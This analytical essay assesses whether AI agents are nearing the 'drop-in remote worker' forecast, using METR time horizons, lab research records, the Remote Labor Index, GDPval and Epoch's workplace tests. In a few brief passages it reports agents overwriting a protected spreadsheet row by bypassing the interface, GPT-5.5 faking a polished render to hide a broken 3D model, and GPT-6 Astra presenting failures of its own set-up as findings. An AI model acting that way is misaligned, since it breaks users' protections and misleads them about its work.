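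One purchase-order task suggests why. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new purchases. Claude kept the spreadsheet intact but also failed, because it missed an approval. These differences come from one run per model and may reflect general ability as much as working style. Still, an application's visible interface often contains warnings, protections and conventions that a script can bypass. Across the two models, agents bypassed the user interface in about a third of tasks.

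How much this matters depends on how much work requires graphical software. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that graphical software is the main tool for 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a collection of more than 1,000 professional tasks. Those tasks also require visual and interface skills that developers have had to train, but a model may be able to do much of the rest through the kind of access it already uses best.

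## Has the remote worker that the argument predicted appeared?

Aschenbrenner thought it strikingly plausible that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027, so his forecast does not come due until the end of that year. As of late November 2026, agents can finish some technical tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. But they fall short of professional standards on most whole projects, and people still direct the research at the companies that build them.

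### Time horizons

METR's time horizons offer some of the clearest support for the forecast. METR first estimates how long skilled people need for each task in its suite. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

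METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January and estimated GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes. It later estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at 16 hours or more. That is at least 270 times as long, and the two models were released about three years apart. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, so estimates of the longest horizons depend on few tasks.

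METR's tasks come with precise instructions and can be scored by a program. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do half of an office's two-day assignments. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added to its suite in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes continued exponential progress in some areas but weaker results on tasks that need judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than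 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Research inside the AI companies

Aschenbrenner's test was whether AI could do the work of an AI researcher, so the AI companies' own records are especially relevant. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

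Agents' success rates varied with the kind of work, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. In a survey, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. But OpenAI concludes that people remain central to the research.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that these records contradict the benchmark trend. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Projections from METR's benchmark imply tasks 41 and 33 times as long.

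Some of this gap comes from how people estimate task times. METR's estimates reflect a generally skilled worker, while an expert who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave a three- or fourfold gap. The records are also not a random sample of research work, because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give agents and may pick easy ones or ones where they are stuck.

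Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data between August and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research but considered that share very uncertain.

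Outsiders cannot check most of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it was proprietary. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Even if METR is right, a faster pace doesn't mean that the remote worker has appeared, because a tool can double a team's output while the team still needs every member. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly used models as assistants, with little fully autonomous work so far.

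The acceleration of AI R&D could still help the forecast come true. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. AI systems would then develop their own successors. If that happened, a remote worker might well appear by the end of 2027, but it would come from better models that AI had helped to build rather than from removing constraints on the models of 2024.

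### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests agents on complete freelance assignments. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours and earned them over $140,000. Each agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

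When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced the test, the best agent scored 2.5%. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. The table shows how the leading results changed.

| Model or agent | Scaffold | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, the best agent at launch | Its own | 2.5% | 6 |
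| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex with computer use | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code with computer use | 8.3% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | Claude Code with computer use | 15.8% | 38 |

For the three newest results, the evaluators removed most of the constraints on Aschenbrenner's list. They gave each agent a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, a mouse and keyboard, up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics processor if needed. The models could reason at length, and they didn't need a month of onboarding because each project was self-contained. Fable 5's work still fell short of the professional's on 84% of projects.

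Some failures suggest a lack of skill or care more than a lack of access. When Fable 5 was asked to redesign a ring, it produced a much better model than earlier systems had, but the prongs that held the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 was asked to build a 3D model of a bathroom and render it. Its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface detail, so it used an image generator to fake an attractive render.

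The RLI may understate what agents can do in an ordinary office, because it includes a lot of architecture, animation, audio and 3D design, which puts agents that struggle with graphical software at a particular disadvantage. METR's curve shows success falling as tasks take humans longer, but this did not happen on the RLI's projects, because models could finish some long coding or digital art projects in minutes but could not do some short jobs, such as transcribing music.

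OpenAI's GDPval is closer to office work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and include writing a legal brief or a sales forecast, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. Experts compared the models' work with that of professionals without knowing which was which. When GDPval launched in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals. Around the same time, no agent could complete more than 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI).

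The contrast probably reflects what the tests leave out. GDPval gives the model the brief, the data and the formatting rules in advance, and the model produces one piece of work. Models seemed to do worse in occupations where people build relationships over time or work out what a client really wants.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for employees. A manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

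In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. More time, tools or computer access would not have prevented this misreading, because the agent already had all the information it needed to suspect its own set-up.

A later round of the test (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*) covered six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general capability index, and none met the employee standard. However, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. A test that drops tasks models have mastered will keep showing failure on the rest, even as agents take over more of the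 job.

Other recent results are more favourable. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam at about 5% of the cost per task. The score includes partial credit, so it doesn't show how many assignments a client would accept.

One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes asking the model to start a business that needs no more than 20 minutes of the owner's time each month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter about upcoming public construction projects. It then read the agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. The essay calls the model "almost" AGI, but its definition excludes most actual jobs because they involve more than using a computer.

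If clients could already replace freelancers with agents, the freelance market would probably show it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, finds that demand is shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. These findings are better evidence that people are working with AI than that agents are simply replacing them, although both companies have a commercial interest in the subject.

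A remote worker could still appear by the end of 2027. The odds of success on the RLI rose about sevenfold between the first results and Fable 5. Another sevenfold rise in the odds would take the automation rate to about 58%, and Anthropic has already released two successors to Fable 5. But part of the earlier rise came from better scaffolds and larger budgets, and those gains may not repeat.

### Reliability

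An employer also needs to know how often an agent will succeed when it repeats the same kind of work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on AA-AnalystAgent correctly in all five attempts. The questions require finding and combining figures in real spreadsheets and reports.

If every question were equally hard, a model with a 91% success rate would get about 62.5% of them right five times in a row, since 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62. Real questions vary in difficulty, so Astra's average for a single attempt was probably below 91%. A manager who can't tell the hard questions from the easy ones would have to check every answer. Claude Opus 4.6 was similarly inconsistent in the macOS tests.

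The same problem limits what a long time horizon means. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at about four hours. If its 50% horizon is 16 hours, fitting METR's formula to both horizons gives a success rate of 1 / (1 + t/16) on a task of t hours. The model would then reach 99% success only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

That is an extrapolation, and the curve may not hold at such high success rates. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and reliable human times for them.

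Unreliability poses a problem for both supporters and critics of the unhobbling argument. An agent that succeeds three times in four has clearly produced the solution itself, which suggests that some obstacle causes the other failure. But an accountant who balances the books three months out of four lacks something that the job requires. Harding and Sharadin's definition of having a capability includes reliable success.

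### What a human plan adds

EnterpriseOps-Gym, a test of agents on business tasks, illustrates how hard it is to tell a hobble from a missing ability. Agents reportedly scored 14 to 35 percentage points higher when given plans written by people.

A defender of the unhobbling argument can point out that the agents carried out the steps themselves. They could evidently do more of the work than their unaided scores suggested, and the plan let them use that ability.

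However, a plan for a particular task contains much more information than a general instruction such as "make a plan first", because someone has already worked out what has to happen and in what order. Fan and colleagues found that strong models solved about as many programming tasks with a plan of their own as without one. The two tests cover different work, but together they suggest that the benefit comes from the quality of the plan.

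The human plans therefore seem to have supplied the planning and released the agents' existing ability to carry out the steps, and a remote worker needs to do both. To measure the two contributions, researchers could compare how well an agent performs with a human plan, its own plan, a human plan for a different task, and a human plan with one wrong step. If the agent follows the wrong step without noticing, it was relying on the plan for much of its reasoning.

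This result fits the weaker version of Aschenbrenner's argument, in which a model has most of the raw ability but must learn a few skills to use it. It doesn't show how much training those skills would take.

### Where the progress came from

Progress since GPT-4 has come from a combination of better base models, more post-training and fewer constraints, and the available estimates cover only part of that progress. Post-training contributed much more than tools and scaffolds in METR's 2024 experiment, while reasoning training and extra thinking time contributed about equally in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

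The RLI gives limited evidence about more recent progress. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Claude Opus 4.8 in the same kind of scaffold, with the same applications and time limit. The difference must come mostly from the model, although Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50 because its tokens cost more.

The new set-up also included a second agent that reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. According to the Center for AI Safety, this improved results because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. A generic review of this kind may release ability the model already has.

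The new set-up's share of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is unclear, because the models changed at the same time. Running the 2025 agents' models in the new set-up would show that share, and would be a good test of whether those models had a large unused ability.

Comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, since Anthropic may have changed both. Outsiders would need separate measurements of the base models. Zvi's *AI #197* mentions that OpenAI has now shared how its base models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. If other developers did the same, researchers could compare improvements in prediction with improvements in finished products. That would still give only a partial answer, because better prediction does not translate directly into better office work.

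### How much unused ability remains?

Some researchers think current models have a large overhang, meaning ability that nobody has yet learned to use. Developers move on to the next model before they have fully explored the last one, and people discovered many of GPT-3's abilities only after its release. Prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolds will keep improving, so in three years people may get much more out of today's models.

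Greenblatt has replied that the overhang has probably shrunk or held steady since GPT-4. Developers now use large-scale reinforcement learning, which should draw out most of what a model can do on the kinds of task it was trained on. He accepts that ability may remain hidden on messier work, where results are hard to check. To estimate how much, he suggests assuming that a model could do as well on messy tasks as it does on those it was trained on.

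Naam's figures allow a rough version of that calculation. He found that benchmark projections exceed real horizons by a factor of 33 to 41, or a little over five doublings. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about 20 months of progress. If a factor of ten comes from how people set the times, the rest equals seven or eight months. Either would be a substantial overhang, but much of the gap may reflect missing ability instead, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

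Greenblatt also thinks that using far more computation per task could match another 6 to 12 months of progress, though at an impractical cost. His forecasts have sometimes been too cautious. According to Zvi, he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. But that forecast was about the pace of research, so its error is little evidence of how much unused ability existing models have.

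Others think the main thing missing is the ability to learn on the job. Dwarkesh Patel, who questioned Aschenbrenner in 2024, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy take this view. When the RLI came out, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, similarly noted that agents have no long-term memory and cannot keep learning from experience, according to Futurism's *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actually Online Freelance Work*.

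A new employee makes mistakes, gets feedback and is usually much better after six months, but a deployed model normally keeps the same weights however many times a manager corrects it. It can read notes from earlier sessions, but notes record facts better than they convey skills. Training the model on the job would also be slow if the only feedback were whether a month-long project had succeeded.

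Defenders of the unhobbling argument reply that this is another removable constraint. Developers could give a model a larger context window, a well-organised record of past work or regular fine-tuning on a company's own corrections. Aschenbrenner had the first in mind when he proposed onboarding models through their context. If a few months of stored experience made an existing model much better at new tasks in the same company, with no other change, that would be good evidence for the reply.

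Developers would still have to show that the model can choose which lessons to keep and apply them in unfamiliar situations. If it could do this only after extensive new training, the training would have taught it an important part of the job. Learning on the job also cannot be the only ability that agents lack, because they still fail most RLI projects, which a freelancer can complete from the brief and files without months of experience with the client.
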